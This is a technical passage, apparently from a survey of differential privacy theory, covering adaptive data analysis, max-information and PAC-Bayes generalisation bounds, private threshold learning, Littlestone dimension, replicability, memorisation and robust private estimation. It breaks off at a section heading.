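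Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, solve this with an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can study the training set freely. To check a result, the analyst submits a function with values between 0 and 1, such as whether a classifier is wrong on an example. Thresholdout then does the following:

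1. Compute the function's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a noisy threshold, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus fresh noise and reduce a budget B by one.
4. Stop answering once the budget reaches zero.

If the analyst has not overfitted, they learn almost nothing about the holdout set from the answer except that the averages agree. The privacy loss therefore depends on B, not on the total number of queries. With n holdout examples and noise of scale σ, the whole interaction is 2B/(σn)-private with respect to the holdout set. Each new function is post-processing of earlier private answers, so the link between privacy and generalisation applies to it however the analyst chose it.

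Dwork and colleagues tested this on data whose labels were unrelated to the attributes. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. The analyst kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and exceeded one standard deviation in size on each. The classifier was a majority vote among the 500 kept attributes with the strongest training correlations. No classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50% on such data, but this one scored over 63% on both sets.

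A short calculation gives the same figure. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, pass both tests by luck, and these have an average holdout correlation of about 0.015. Their combined vote leans towards the right label by 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 22, so it is right on 63% of the holdout examples. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to select attributes and to test the result.

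When the analyst queried the holdout set through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy, which was the size of the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad ones can grow only quadratically. The constants are also large. Suppose an analyst asks 10,000 queries, wants every answer within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and sets the budget at 100. Dwork and colleagues' theorem then requires about 200 million holdout examples, whereas a fresh sample for each query would take only 6.5 million in total.

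### Better bounds for adaptive queries

An analyst who needs an answer to every query, and not only a warning about overfitting, can use a mechanism that adds Gaussian noise to each average. The first analysis of such private mechanisms required about √k/τ^2.5 examples to answer k adaptive queries to within error τ, and Bassily and colleagues reduced this to √k/τ², ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proof strengthens the bound on the expected gap with a thought experiment. Suppose a private mechanism has a small probability p of giving an answer that is far from the truth. A monitor runs the mechanism on about 1/p independent datasets and uses the true distribution to pick the query with the largest error. The monitor only post-processes private outputs, so it is private too. But it would find a bad query more often than the bound on the expected gap allows, so p must be smaller than supposed.

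The monitor argument gives the best possible rate but large constants. In *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) concede that this line of research had had little impact on practice, because splitting the data did better unless datasets were enormous. Their proof instead considers a new dataset drawn, after the mechanism has given all its answers, from the posterior distribution, meaning the distribution of datasets given those answers. Replacing the actual dataset with the new one doesn't change the joint distribution of datasets and answers. If the answers usually match the actual dataset, they must therefore usually match the new one, so they must be close to the posterior average. Privacy then guarantees that the posterior average is close to the population average, since the answers reveal little about any one record.

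Suppose the answers are within a of the sample averages except with probability b. For any c, d > 0, they are then within

a + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the population averages, except with probability b/c + δ/d. For the example of 10,000 queries, optimising this bound for Gaussian noise gives a little over 900,000 examples, about a seventh of what separate samples would need. Below roughly 300 queries, separate samples still need less data.

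### Max-information

These results concern averages that an analyst asks for. For a trained network, the relevant event is that the network overfits its own training set, and max-information, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, covers any such event. Let S be the training set and S° an independent dataset from the same distribution. The β-approximate max-information of a learner M is the smallest κ for which every event E satisfies

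Pr[(S, M(S)) ∈ E] ≤ e^κ · Pr[(S°, M(S)) ∈ E] + β

On the right side, the dataset has nothing to do with the model, so ordinary statistics apply. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the model's loss on S° is lower than its true risk by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). The chance of the same gap on the model's own training set is then at most

e^(κ − 2nt²) + β

A max-information that is small compared with n therefore guarantees a small gap.

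Dwork and colleagues bounded κ only for pure DP, which DP-SGD does not satisfy. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, extend the bound to (ε, δ)-DP with explicit constants. For β above nδ, let β₀ = β − nδ. Then

κ ≤ nε²/8 + ε · √((n/2) · ln(1/β₀)) + (nδ/β₀) · c

where c = e^(2ε) + ε − 1 + e^√(32 ln(1/β₀)/n). Group privacy alone would give κ ≤ nε, because an independent dataset may differ from S in all n records. But independent records rarely all push the output in the same direction. The proof writes the logarithm of the probability ratio as a sum with one term per record. Apart from rare failures, whose cost appears in the last part of the bound, each term contributes at most ε²/8 on average, and their random variation produces the middle part.

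For n = 50,000, ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and β = 0.01, group privacy gives κ ≤ 5,000, the bound of Dwork and colleagues gives κ ≤ 286, and the new bound gives κ ≤ 96. With κ = 96, the chance of a generalisation gap above 3.2 percentage points is at most 2%. This is stronger than the swapping argument, which limited only the average gap, to 5 points. At ε = 1, the 3.2-point limit rises to 26 points.

### Why β must be at least nδ

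Lampert and colleagues show that a better proof could not remove the restriction on β. Their example is a mechanism that publishes nothing with probability 1 − nδ and otherwise publishes one training record, chosen at random, together with its position in the dataset. Changing one record matters only if the mechanism publishes that record, which happens with probability δ, so the mechanism is (0, δ)-private.

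Suppose that each record is equally likely to have any of M values, and let E be the event that the mechanism publishes a record that matches the dataset at the stated position. For the true dataset, E has probability nδ. For an independent dataset, a published record matches only by luck, so the probability is nδ/M. The definition of max-information then requires

nδ ≤ e^κ · nδ/M + β

If β is smaller than nδ, κ must be at least ln M + ln(1 − β/(nδ)). This lower bound grows without limit as M increases, so κ has no upper bound that depends only on n, ε, δ and β.

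With 50,000 training images and the common choice of δ = 10⁻⁵, nδ is 0.5, so any resulting generalisation bound could fail with probability one half or more. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁷ lowers nδ to 0.005.

Rényi DP avoids the problem, because it converts to (ε, δ)-DP at any δ. For a (λ, ε)-Rényi private learner and any β between 0 and 1, Lampert and colleagues prove

κ ≤ v + 2√(v · ln(2/β)) + ln(2/β)/(λ − 1)

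where v = (n/8) · (ε + ln(8/β)/(λ − 1))². The quantity in brackets plays the role of ε, and the leading part has the same form as before. When privacy is weak, a second bound that is linear in n can be smaller.

When training uses every example exactly once, analysing DP-SGD directly gives a tighter bound than the general theorems in most settings. Splitting the same data into more, smaller batches improves the bound, but DP-SGD adds noise at every step, so very small batches would ruin the model.

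### PAC-Bayes bounds with a private prior

PAC-Bayes theory gives bounds for a classifier whose parameters come from a probability distribution. The analyst chooses a distribution π, the prior, before seeing the data, and another distribution ρ, the posterior, afterwards. Let R̂ be the average training error of networks drawn from ρ, and R their average true error. With probability at least 1 − α, every choice of ρ satisfies

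kl(R̂ ‖ R) ≤ (KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln(2√n/α))/n

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The left side is the same divergence between two biased coins:

kl(q ‖ p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A prior chosen without data is usually far from any network that works well. In a large network the divergence can then exceed n, and the bound becomes vacuous. If the prior instead comes from a private learner with small max-information, the analyst can use the training data to choose it at a known cost. The bound becomes

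kl(R̂ ‖ R) ≤ (KL(ρ ‖ π) + κ + ln(4√n/α))/n

where κ is the max-information at β = α/2. Only the prior has to come from private training. Ordinary training can then move the posterior away from it, and the KL term pays for the move. In 2018 Dziugaite and Roy had already learned a prior this way with pure DP, but Lampert and colleagues point out that the training they ran was only an approximation that the guarantee did not formally cover.

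Lampert and colleagues trained the prior with DP-SGD on all the training images, then trained the posterior to minimise the bound. They fixed a grid of at most 100 training settings and ten prior variances in advance, so correcting for multiple choices was enough to keep the bounds valid at 95% confidence. The table gives errors and bounds in per cent, averaged over three runs. "One pass" means training used each image once, and "random batches" means each step sampled images independently, often over several passes.

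| Network | Source of prior | κ | Training error, private model | Bound | Training error, posterior | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.2 million parameters | No data | – | – | – | 10.4 | 32.5 |
| MNIST, 1.2 million | DP-SGD, one pass | 1,381 | 23.8 | 33.7 | 16.3 | 27.3 |
| MNIST, 1.2 million | DP-SGD, random batches | 1,224 | 16.4 | 24.8 | 14.4 | 23.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 9,946 | No data | – | – | – | 59.1 | 73.8 |
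| CIFAR-10, 9,946 | DP-SGD, random batches | 757 | 70.5 | 78.0 | 53.4 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5.9 million | No data | – | – | – | – | Vacuous |
| CIFAR-10, 5.9 million | DP-SGD, random batches | 342 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 62.9 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 13.2 million | No data | – | – | – | – | Vacuous |
| CIFAR-10, 13.2 million | DP-SGD, random batches | 757 | 78.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 | 75.7 |

On MNIST, the prior chosen without data led to the lowest training error but not the best bound, because the posterior had to move far from the prior.

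The private model with 9,946 parameters shows how to get from κ to a bound. Here the posterior is the prior itself, so the KL term is zero. With n = 50,000, κ = 757 and α = 0.05, the right side is

(757 + 9.8)/50,000 ≈ 0.0153

The training error is 0.705, so the bound is the largest p for which kl(0.705 ‖ p) is at most 0.0153. This divergence is about 0.011 at p = 0.77 and about 0.0153 at p = 0.78, so the true error is at most about 0.780. The correction for choosing among settings adds less than 0.001. A simpler formula, R ≤ R̂ + √(0.0153/2), would give 0.793.

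### How much a loose bound is worth

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 is wrong 90% of the time, so an error bound of 78% proves that the network learned something that carries over to new images. The bound needs no test set, and its formula doesn't include the number of parameters. Lampert and colleagues know of no earlier non-vacuous bounds for networks of this size, trained with an algorithm used in practice, that require neither compressing the network nor setting data aside.

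But 78% is only an upper limit, and the true error could be very close to the training error of 70.5%. Most of the error is already present on the training images, because the bound requires heavy noise that keeps the network from fitting them. LipNeXt, by comparison, misclassifies only 7.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Less noise would allow a better fit but weaken the guarantee. With pure DP at ε = 1 and the same training error, the bound would be about 89%, barely below the error rate of random guessing.

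A held-out test set is enough for anyone who only wants to know a network's error, since 10,000 images give a margin of only 1.4 points. Lampert and colleagues accept that splitting the data gives valid bounds, but object that it doesn't explain why the first stage of training did not overfit. Their bound covers the whole training process, but it is less clear how much it explains, since most networks generalise without nearly this much noise.

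They warn against using their results as a guide for practitioners, because bounds that hold for every data distribution are necessarily conservative and often loose. At a fixed ε, κ grows in proportion to n, so κ/n settles near ε²/8 however much data there is. By this analysis, guaranteeing better generalisation requires stronger privacy, not just more data. In practice, more data makes stronger privacy easier to achieve, because training on a larger dataset can tolerate more noise. None of these bounds covers error under attack, which needs a separate analysis of adversarial training.

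### Generalisation without privacy

Yeom and colleagues used a leaky training algorithm to show that a small generalisation gap does not imply privacy. In a simpler example, a learner trains on 999 of its 1,000 records and attaches the remaining one, in full, to the finished model. The attachment does not affect the predictions, so the gap barely changes. But replacing that record always changes the output, so the learner is not (ε, δ)-private for any finite ε and any δ below 1.

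In *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees*, Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016) point out that a learner could encode its entire training set in the model without violating the usual definition of generalisation. Anyone who decoded it could write a function that equals 1 on the training records and 0 elsewhere, so that its average is 1 on the training set and close to 0 on new data. They therefore define robust generalisation, which requires that, except with small probability, nobody who sees the learner's output can find a function whose average on the training set differs much from its average on the population.

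A learner can satisfy robust generalisation even if its output includes one of its 1,000 training records. If it trains privately on the other 999, someone who reads the output is unlikely to find a function that overfits those records. For a function with values between 0 and 1, the included record can shift the average over all 1,000 by at most 0.001. Robust generalisation therefore limits what the output reveals about the training set as a whole, but it can leave a single person's record exposed.

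Cummings and colleagues also define a stronger property, perfect generalisation. For almost every training set, the distribution of the learner's output must be close to one that a simulator could produce from the population alone. They prove that robust generalisation is strictly weaker than differential privacy, which is strictly weaker than perfect generalisation. A perfectly generalising learner can be turned into a private one with little loss. A private learner also generalises perfectly, but only with a parameter larger by a factor of about √n, and they prove that this increase is unavoidable.

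The noisy average over 1,000 people illustrates the loss. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, four times the most that one person could change the result. If the people's numbers have a standard deviation of 25, the average of a random sample typically differs from the population average by about 0.8, twice the noise. The published figure therefore hides each person's number well but still shows whether the sample average was above or below the population average.

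Differential privacy is preserved under both post-processing and adaptive composition, so researchers can build private procedures from separate parts, as *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) points out. This gives it a practical advantage over robust generalisation, which is preserved under post-processing but not always under adaptive composition.

Privacy is also a stronger requirement than robust generalisation. Cummings and colleagues prove that any learnable class of classifiers can be learned with robust generalisation, using at most a logarithmic factor more examples. Private learners that must return a classifier from the class cannot learn even the classifiers that split the real line at a single cut-off point.

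## Learning a threshold privately

Finding a cut-off on a line is one of the simplest problems in machine learning. Suppose a bank approves every loan applicant whose income is above a certain cut-off. A learner sees past applicants' incomes and the bank's decisions, and has to predict new decisions. Without privacy, it can use the lowest approved income in the data as its cut-off. It errs only on incomes between the true cut-off and its own. For the error to exceed 10%, none of the n training examples can come from the tenth of applicants just above the true cut-off. This has probability at most 0.9ⁿ, which is below 5% for n = 29.

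That number doesn't depend on the domain X, the set of possible incomes. It is 29 whether incomes are whole pounds up to 100,000 or any real numbers, because the argument only concerns the share of applicants in a region. But this learner publishes one applicant's exact income, which a private learner cannot do. A private learner also needs more data as the domain grows.

### Pure and approximate privacy

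Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) use an even simpler task in *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization*, the interior point problem, in which an algorithm must return any value between the smallest and largest in a dataset. A private algorithm for this task can learn a threshold by finding a cut-off among the records near the decision boundary. Conversely, if we label the lower half of a dataset "no" and the upper half "yes", a private threshold learner finds an interior point. The two tasks are therefore equivalent for proper learners, which must return a threshold rather than some other classifier.

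Without privacy, any record solves the interior point problem. Under pure ε-DP, consider a dataset in which all n records equal x, so that x is the only right answer. If the algorithm succeeds with probability 0.9, group privacy forces it to return x with probability at least 0.9 · e^(−εn) on every other dataset too. This holds for all |X| values of x at once, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

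n ≥ ln(0.9 · |X|)/ε

At ε = 0.1, that is at least 221 records for 32-bit numbers and 443 for 64-bit numbers. A learner can match this growth with the exponential mechanism, which here picks each cut-off with probability proportional to e^(−εk/2), where k is the number of mistakes the cut-off makes on the training data. Feldman and Xiao proved in 2015 that improper learners, which may return any classifier, also need a number of examples proportional to log |X|.

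The argument does not apply to approximate DP, because group privacy then adds a multiple of δ that grows exponentially with n. The number of examples needed grows only with log* |X|, the number of times you must take the base-2 logarithm of |X| before the result is 1 or less. For 65,536 the successive results are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* is 4. The table shows how the sample size grows, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

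| Domain size | No privacy | Pure DP, log₂ \|X\| | Approximate DP, log* \|X\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 2³² | 1 | 32 | 5 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 1 | 64 | 5 |
| 2^65,536 | 1 | 65,536 | 5 |
| Infinite | 1 | Impossible | Impossible |

It took nearly a decade to find an algorithm that needs so few examples. The first approximate-DP learner, from 2013, needed about 8^(log* |X|). For 64-bit numbers that is 32,768, far more than the 64 in the pure-DP column, so it improved on pure DP only for extremely large domains. *Privately Learning Thresholds* (2019) reduced the growth to (log* |X|)^1.5, and Cohen, Lyu and colleagues then reduced it to about log* |X|.

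Their algorithm places the domain at the leaves of a binary tree and follows a path from the root towards a crowded region. It replaces each record with the level at which the record leaves the path. There are only log₂ |X| levels, so finding an interior point among them is the same problem on a much smaller domain. The branch at the level it finds contains some records but not all, so its leftmost or rightmost leaf lies between two records. After about log* |X| rounds the domain is tiny. The improvement came from proving that the privacy losses of the rounds need not add up, because each round uses up a different small set of records.

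No private algorithm can avoid the dependence on log* |X|. *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (2015) proved this for proper learners, and *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) extended it to improper ones. The later proof uses Ramsey's theorem to find, for any learner with m examples, a large set of k points on which the answer at a point depends almost only on how many training examples lie below it. As that number increases, the probability of answering "yes" must jump somewhere. Moving the training example at the jump to different positions produces about k different output distributions. Privacy requires these distributions to be close, which limits their number to about 2^(m²). Since k grows without limit as the domain grows, no fixed m is enough for an infinite domain.

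Rounding incomes to whole pounds makes the domain finite, but it helps only if few applicants have incomes that round to the same value as the cut-off. The impossibility result applies to learners that must work for every distribution, including those where nearly all incomes lie within a tiny interval whose location is unknown.

### A game of counting mistakes

Thresholds are hard to learn privately because an opponent can force many mistakes in an online game. In each round, the opponent names a point, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent then chooses the true label. Some classifier in the class must fit all the labels chosen. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the number of mistakes the opponent can force the best possible learner to make.

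Suppose there are eight possible cut-offs, 1 to 8, and a point's label is "yes" if it is at or above the cut-off. The opponent asks about the point 4. If the learner answers "yes", the opponent announces "no", which leaves the cut-offs 5 to 8. The opponent then asks about 6, contradicts the learner again and leaves two cut-offs. A third question forces a third mistake and leaves one cut-off. The learner can limit its mistakes to three by always giving the answer that most of the remaining cut-offs would give, since each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. The Littlestone dimension is therefore log₂ 8 = 3. With infinitely many cut-offs, the opponent can force mistakes forever.

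An infinite domain doesn't always have this effect. Suppose each classifier answers "yes" at exactly one real number. The learner can answer "no" until its first mistake, which reveals the number, so the Littlestone dimension is 1.

A hypothesis class is privately learnable under approximate DP exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran proved that private learnability implies a finite dimension, and Bun, Livni and Moran proved the converse in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020). The five researchers merged the two papers in 2022.

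The first direction follows from the result on thresholds. A theorem from mathematical logic implies that a class of Littlestone dimension d contains a copy of the threshold problem on about log₂ d points. A private learner for the class must also solve that problem, so it needs at least on the order of log* d examples. If d is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough.

For the converse, Bun, Livni and Moran introduced global stability. A learner is globally stable if, for each data distribution, some single classifier comes out with probability at least η when the learner trains on a fresh random sample. They start from an online learner that never makes more than d mistakes and run it on random data. After d mistakes it must have found the true classifier, or the opponent could force another one. If it usually makes fewer, they run it on two separate samples:

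1. If the two resulting classifiers often agree, some classifier comes out frequently, and the learner is already globally stable.
2. If they disagree at a point x, guess the label of x with a coin flip.
3. Add x with the guessed label to the sample whose classifier got it wrong, which forces one more mistake.
4. Repeat with pairs of these extended samples until the learner has made d mistakes.

If all the guesses are right, the learner ends with the true classifier. The learner may need up to 2^d guesses, so η can be tiny.

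A private learner can then be built from a globally stable one. It runs the stable learner on many separate samples, counts how often each classifier appears, adds noise to the counts and keeps only classifiers with high noisy counts. One person's record affects only one run, so the noise can hide its effect on the counts. The exponential mechanism then uses fresh data to pick an accurate classifier from this short list.

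If a learner always fits its training data, any classifier it returns with probability at least η must also generalise. A classifier with true error a fits n independent random examples with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so the learner returns it with at most that probability. Therefore η ≤ (1 − a)ⁿ ≤ e^(−an), which gives a ≤ ln(1/η)/n.

This proof shows that private learning is possible but does not give a practical method. For d = 3 and an error of 10%, the theorem on global stability requires about 700 trillion examples in a single run and guarantees an η of only 1 in 2,048. Bun, Livni and Moran caution against treating the equivalence as an efficient way to convert online learners into private ones.

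### How many examples private learning needs

Later work reduced the number of examples needed from doubly exponential in d to about d⁶, and *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) reduced it to about d⁵. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) reduced it further, to the order of d log d. It uses the exponential mechanism to choose among candidates built from the data, with a bonus for simpler ones, so that a candidate that exists only because of one record is unlikely to be chosen. These bounds apply to the number of examples, not computing time.

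Thresholds over 64-bit numbers have Littlestone dimension 64, but the number of examples a private learner needs grows only with log* |X|. Several researchers therefore conjectured that every class with a small VC dimension can be learned privately from few examples, and that the number grows similarly slowly with the Littlestone dimension d. Stemmer and Tsfadia disproved this in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (November 2026). They constructed classes of VC dimension 2 that an ordinary learner can learn from a constant number of examples, while a private learner needs on the order of d log d. Moran and Yan's bound is therefore the best possible bound that depends on d alone, up to a constant factor.

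The proof starts from a hidden chain of m nested sets of words, where m = d − 2. Each informative example shows one set, and the task is to name a word in the largest set. Without privacy, one example is enough, because every word in a smaller set is also in the largest. Any correct word first appears at some level of the chain. If we delete the examples from that level, the missing set could be any of (m + 1)⁴ equally likely sets, and the word can be new in at most one of them. The algorithm therefore has to rely on the few examples from that level, and privacy limits their influence unless each of the m levels has enough examples. Stemmer and Tsfadia then design a class for which any accurate private learner would also solve this task.

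### Replicability

Impagliazzo, Lei, Pitassi and Sorrell proposed a stronger version of global stability in 2022. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if two research teams that draw separate samples from the same population, but use the same random numbers r, get exactly the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ:

Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

Suppose two teams compute averages that differ by 0.1, and both round to the same grid with spacing 10. They use the shared random numbers to position the grid. Their results differ only if a rounding boundary falls between the averages, which happens with probability 1%.

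Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Stability is Stable* that replicability and approximate DP are statistically equivalent for tasks with finitely many possible outputs. To make a replicable algorithm private, they run it on separate samples with the same random numbers and privately select the most common output. This conversion requires few extra examples. It also implies that no replicable algorithm can learn thresholds over an infinite domain.

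The other conversion, from private to replicable, roughly squares the number of examples. A private algorithm that uses enough data has similar output distributions on most samples from the same population. Two teams can then use shared random numbers to draw the same output from their slightly different distributions. The extra data is sometimes unavoidable. To estimate the biases of d coins, a private algorithm needs about √d examples and a replicable one needs about d.

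The second conversion can also take too much computation. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues show this with a task that supplies many encryptions of the same secret bit and asks for any encryption of that bit. A private algorithm can pick one at random and scramble it into a fresh encryption. An efficient replicable algorithm would turn all encryptions of 0 into one standard encryption and all encryptions of 1 into another. This would break the encryption, so no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions about public-key cryptography. Conversely, any computational gap between privacy and replicability implies that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

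A parity function indicates whether the number of 1s in a hidden subset of the input bits is odd. Efficient private learners could already learn parities over arbitrary distributions. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gives the first efficient replicable learner for this task, which closes some of the apparent gap between efficient private and replicable learning.

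### Memorising rare examples

Privacy can also reduce accuracy when the amount of data is fixed. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) considers data made up of many subgroups, such as bird species photographed from different angles. A few subgroups are common and many are rare. A subgroup that appears once among n examples may have a true frequency of about 1/n, in which case fitting its label will help on new data, or a far lower one. The learner cannot distinguish the two cases, so it has to fit the useless examples to avoid missing the useful ones.

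Feldman calls a label memorised if the model predicts it much more often with the example in the training set than without it:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on example i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on example i, trained without i]

In the simplest version of the model, every member of a subgroup is identical. Let τ be the expected frequency of a subgroup that appears exactly once in the data. Feldman proves that

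expected error ≥ best possible error + τ · (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong)

Suppose n = 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 subgroups, and the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subgroup, and τ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten classes and a subgroup's label can't be predicted from other subgroups, the best possible error is about 15%. A learner that guesses the label for subgroups it has seen only once has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

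Differential privacy limits how well a model can fit such examples. If all ten labels are equally likely given the rest of the data, an ε-private model gets a label it has seen only once right with probability at most e^ε/10. At ε = 1 this bound is 27%, which lowers accuracy in the example by at least about 6 points. Above ε = 2.3 the bound exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the model. The loss is also smaller when the labels of rare examples can be predicted from other data.

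Private training can reduce accuracy more for smaller groups of people. Feldman compares two groups with 5,000 subgroups each, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. At ε ≈ 1.8, accuracy falls by at least about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller.

Experiments support the mechanism. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that networks memorise some training images that significantly improve accuracy on visually similar test images. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves for a two-layer network that the clipping and noise in DP-SGD suppress this memorisation and raise the error most on rare, atypical data. Its experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are consistent with the proof.

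This is consistent with the proof that private learners generalise. Feldman shows that average memorisation equals the expected generalisation gap, apart from a negligible difference between training on n and n − 1 examples. Privacy therefore limits both, but a learner can have a small gap because it does badly on both its training data and new data. The table gives approximate errors, in per cent, for three learners in the 50,000-example case.

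| Learner | Training error | Error on new data | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every example | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Guesses on examples seen once | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Always guesses | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The last learner does not use its data, so it is perfectly private and has no generalisation gap, but it is wrong nine times out of ten.

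## Estimating a mean robustly and privately

Private learning limits how much one record can influence the result. Statisticians have worked towards a similar goal since the 1960s, though their reason is that real datasets contain errors and sometimes forgeries. They call an estimator robust if it stays close to the true value after an attacker who has seen the whole dataset replaces a fraction η of its n records. This attacker changes the data used to compute the estimate, whereas the attackers of image classifiers changed only a test input.

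### The average and the median

The ordinary average is neither robust nor private. If one of 1,000 people reports 10 billion, the average moves by about 10 million. Since one person can move the average by any amount, no fixed amount of noise can always hide the change. The noisy average over 1,000 people was private only because every number had to lie between 0 and 100.

The median, the middle value of the sorted data, does not depend on how large or small the extreme values are. An attacker who controls fewer than half of the records cannot move it outside the range of the uncorrupted records. But the median of an odd number of records is one person's exact value, so publishing it breaks privacy.

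Adding noise in proportion to the median's sensitivity does not help. Suppose values can range from 0 to 100, and 501 of 1,001 people hold 0 while the other 500 hold 100. The median is 0, but if one person switches from 0 to 100, it jumps to 100. Its sensitivity is therefore 100, about a thousand times that of the average over the same people. Hardly any real dataset looks like this, so a statistician can ignore the case, but differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset.

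*Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives this as one of two reasons why robustness does not directly imply privacy. The other is that privacy has to hide ordinary records as well as outliers. A robustness guarantee only keeps the estimate near the truth, so a single ordinary record could still move the estimate within that margin.

Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, directly measure how far an estimate moves when records change. On Gaussian data, the median's error is of order 1/√n both before and after one record changes, so the usual guarantee allows the median to move by that much, but it actually moves only by order 1/n. In d dimensions, they prove that any estimator with the best possible error must sometimes move by at least the order of η + √(ηd/n) when an attacker replaces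 a fraction η of the records. For a single record this is about √d/n, far below the estimator's own error of √(d/n). A little noise could therefore be enough for privacy on typical data, but the difficulty is keeping the estimator private on untypical data too.

### Propose, test, release

Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, solved this by checking privately whether the data are typical before answering. For the median, the procedure runs as follows:

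1. Estimate the spread s of the data privately, and divide the number line into bins of width s/n^(1/3). The bin width is the proposed limit on how far one record can move the median.
2. Count how many records would have to change to push the median out of its bin, and add Laplace noise to the count.
3. If the noisy count is below (ln n)² + 2, give no answer.
4. Otherwise, publish the median with Laplace noise in proportion to the bin width.

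Suppose 100,000 incomes, in thousands, have a spread (the distance between the quartiles) of 20. The bins are 0.43 wide. If the incomes follow a bell curve, about 1,160 people fall into the median's bin. If the median is in the middle of that bin, an attacker would have to change about 580 records to push it out. This is well above the threshold of 135, so the test passes. If the median lies near the edge of its bin, the algorithm tries again with the bins shifted by half a width. On the dataset of zeros and hundreds, one change can move the median out of its bin, so the algorithm almost certainly returns no answer.

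One record can change the count by at most 1, so adding noise to the count hides that record's effect on the decision to answer. Privacy fails only if the noise makes a dangerously small count look large. With 100,000 records and Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, the probability of this is below one in a million even at ε = 0.1. Because of this small chance of failure, the complete procedure satisfies approximate DP, with a privacy parameter of 6ε.

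The added noise makes the estimate less accurate. At ε = 1 per step, the noise on the median income is about 0.43, roughly seven times the median's ordinary sampling error. Dwork and Lei point out that narrower bins also work, as long as their width shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n. But as a general way to make robust estimators private, propose-test-release still loses more accuracy than necessary. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, put the loss at a factor of about 1/ε compared with their own method.

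### From privacy to robustness

A private estimator is automatically somewhat robust. Suppose an ε-private estimator has a probability β of missing the true value by more than α on clean data. By group privacy, the probability of such a miss after k changed records is at most

e^(kε) · β

With β = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.5 and k = 20, the bound is e¹⁰ · 10⁻⁶, or about 2%. It rises to 73% at 27 changed records and exceeds 100% at 28, where it no longer guarantees anything.

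The estimator can tolerate roughly ln(1/β)/ε changed records, where β is its failure probability, whatever the size of the dataset. The fraction it can tolerate therefore shrinks as the dataset grows. For example, twenty records are 2% of a dataset of 1,000 but 0.002% of a dataset of one million. A failure probability of 5% would satisfy most analysts, but at ε = 0.5 it gives no guaranteed protection against six changed records.

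Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) show in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that for a private estimator to tolerate a fixed fraction of bad records, its failure probability β must shrink exponentially with the number of records n. With 10,000 records, 5% of them corrupted and ε = 0.5, β must be below e^(−250), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

Most randomised algorithms could meet such a demand by running many times and taking the median answer, since the failure probability β would fall exponentially with the number of runs. But under basic composition, ε grows in proportion to the number of runs, and ln(1/β) grows no faster, so repetition does not improve the ratio of ln(1/β) to ε.

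The estimator must be designed to achieve this small failure probability, β. Georgiev and Hopkins compare polynomial-time algorithms for estimating a mean that has only s nonzero coordinates. The number of examples needed grows with s² · ln(1/β) for one algorithm and with s² + ln(1/β) for another. Only the second can make β small enough to be automatically robust without needing too many examples. For many statistical problems, the best known private estimators have failure probabilities this small, but they often take exponential time.

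Approximate DP weakens the argument, because each changed record also adds δ to the bound, and the next record multiplies the total. In the example with 20 changed records, a δ of 10⁻⁵ raises the bound from 2% to 36%. Tolerating a fixed fraction of bad records requires δ to be exponentially small too, far below the values people normally choose.

### Scoring candidates by how many records must change

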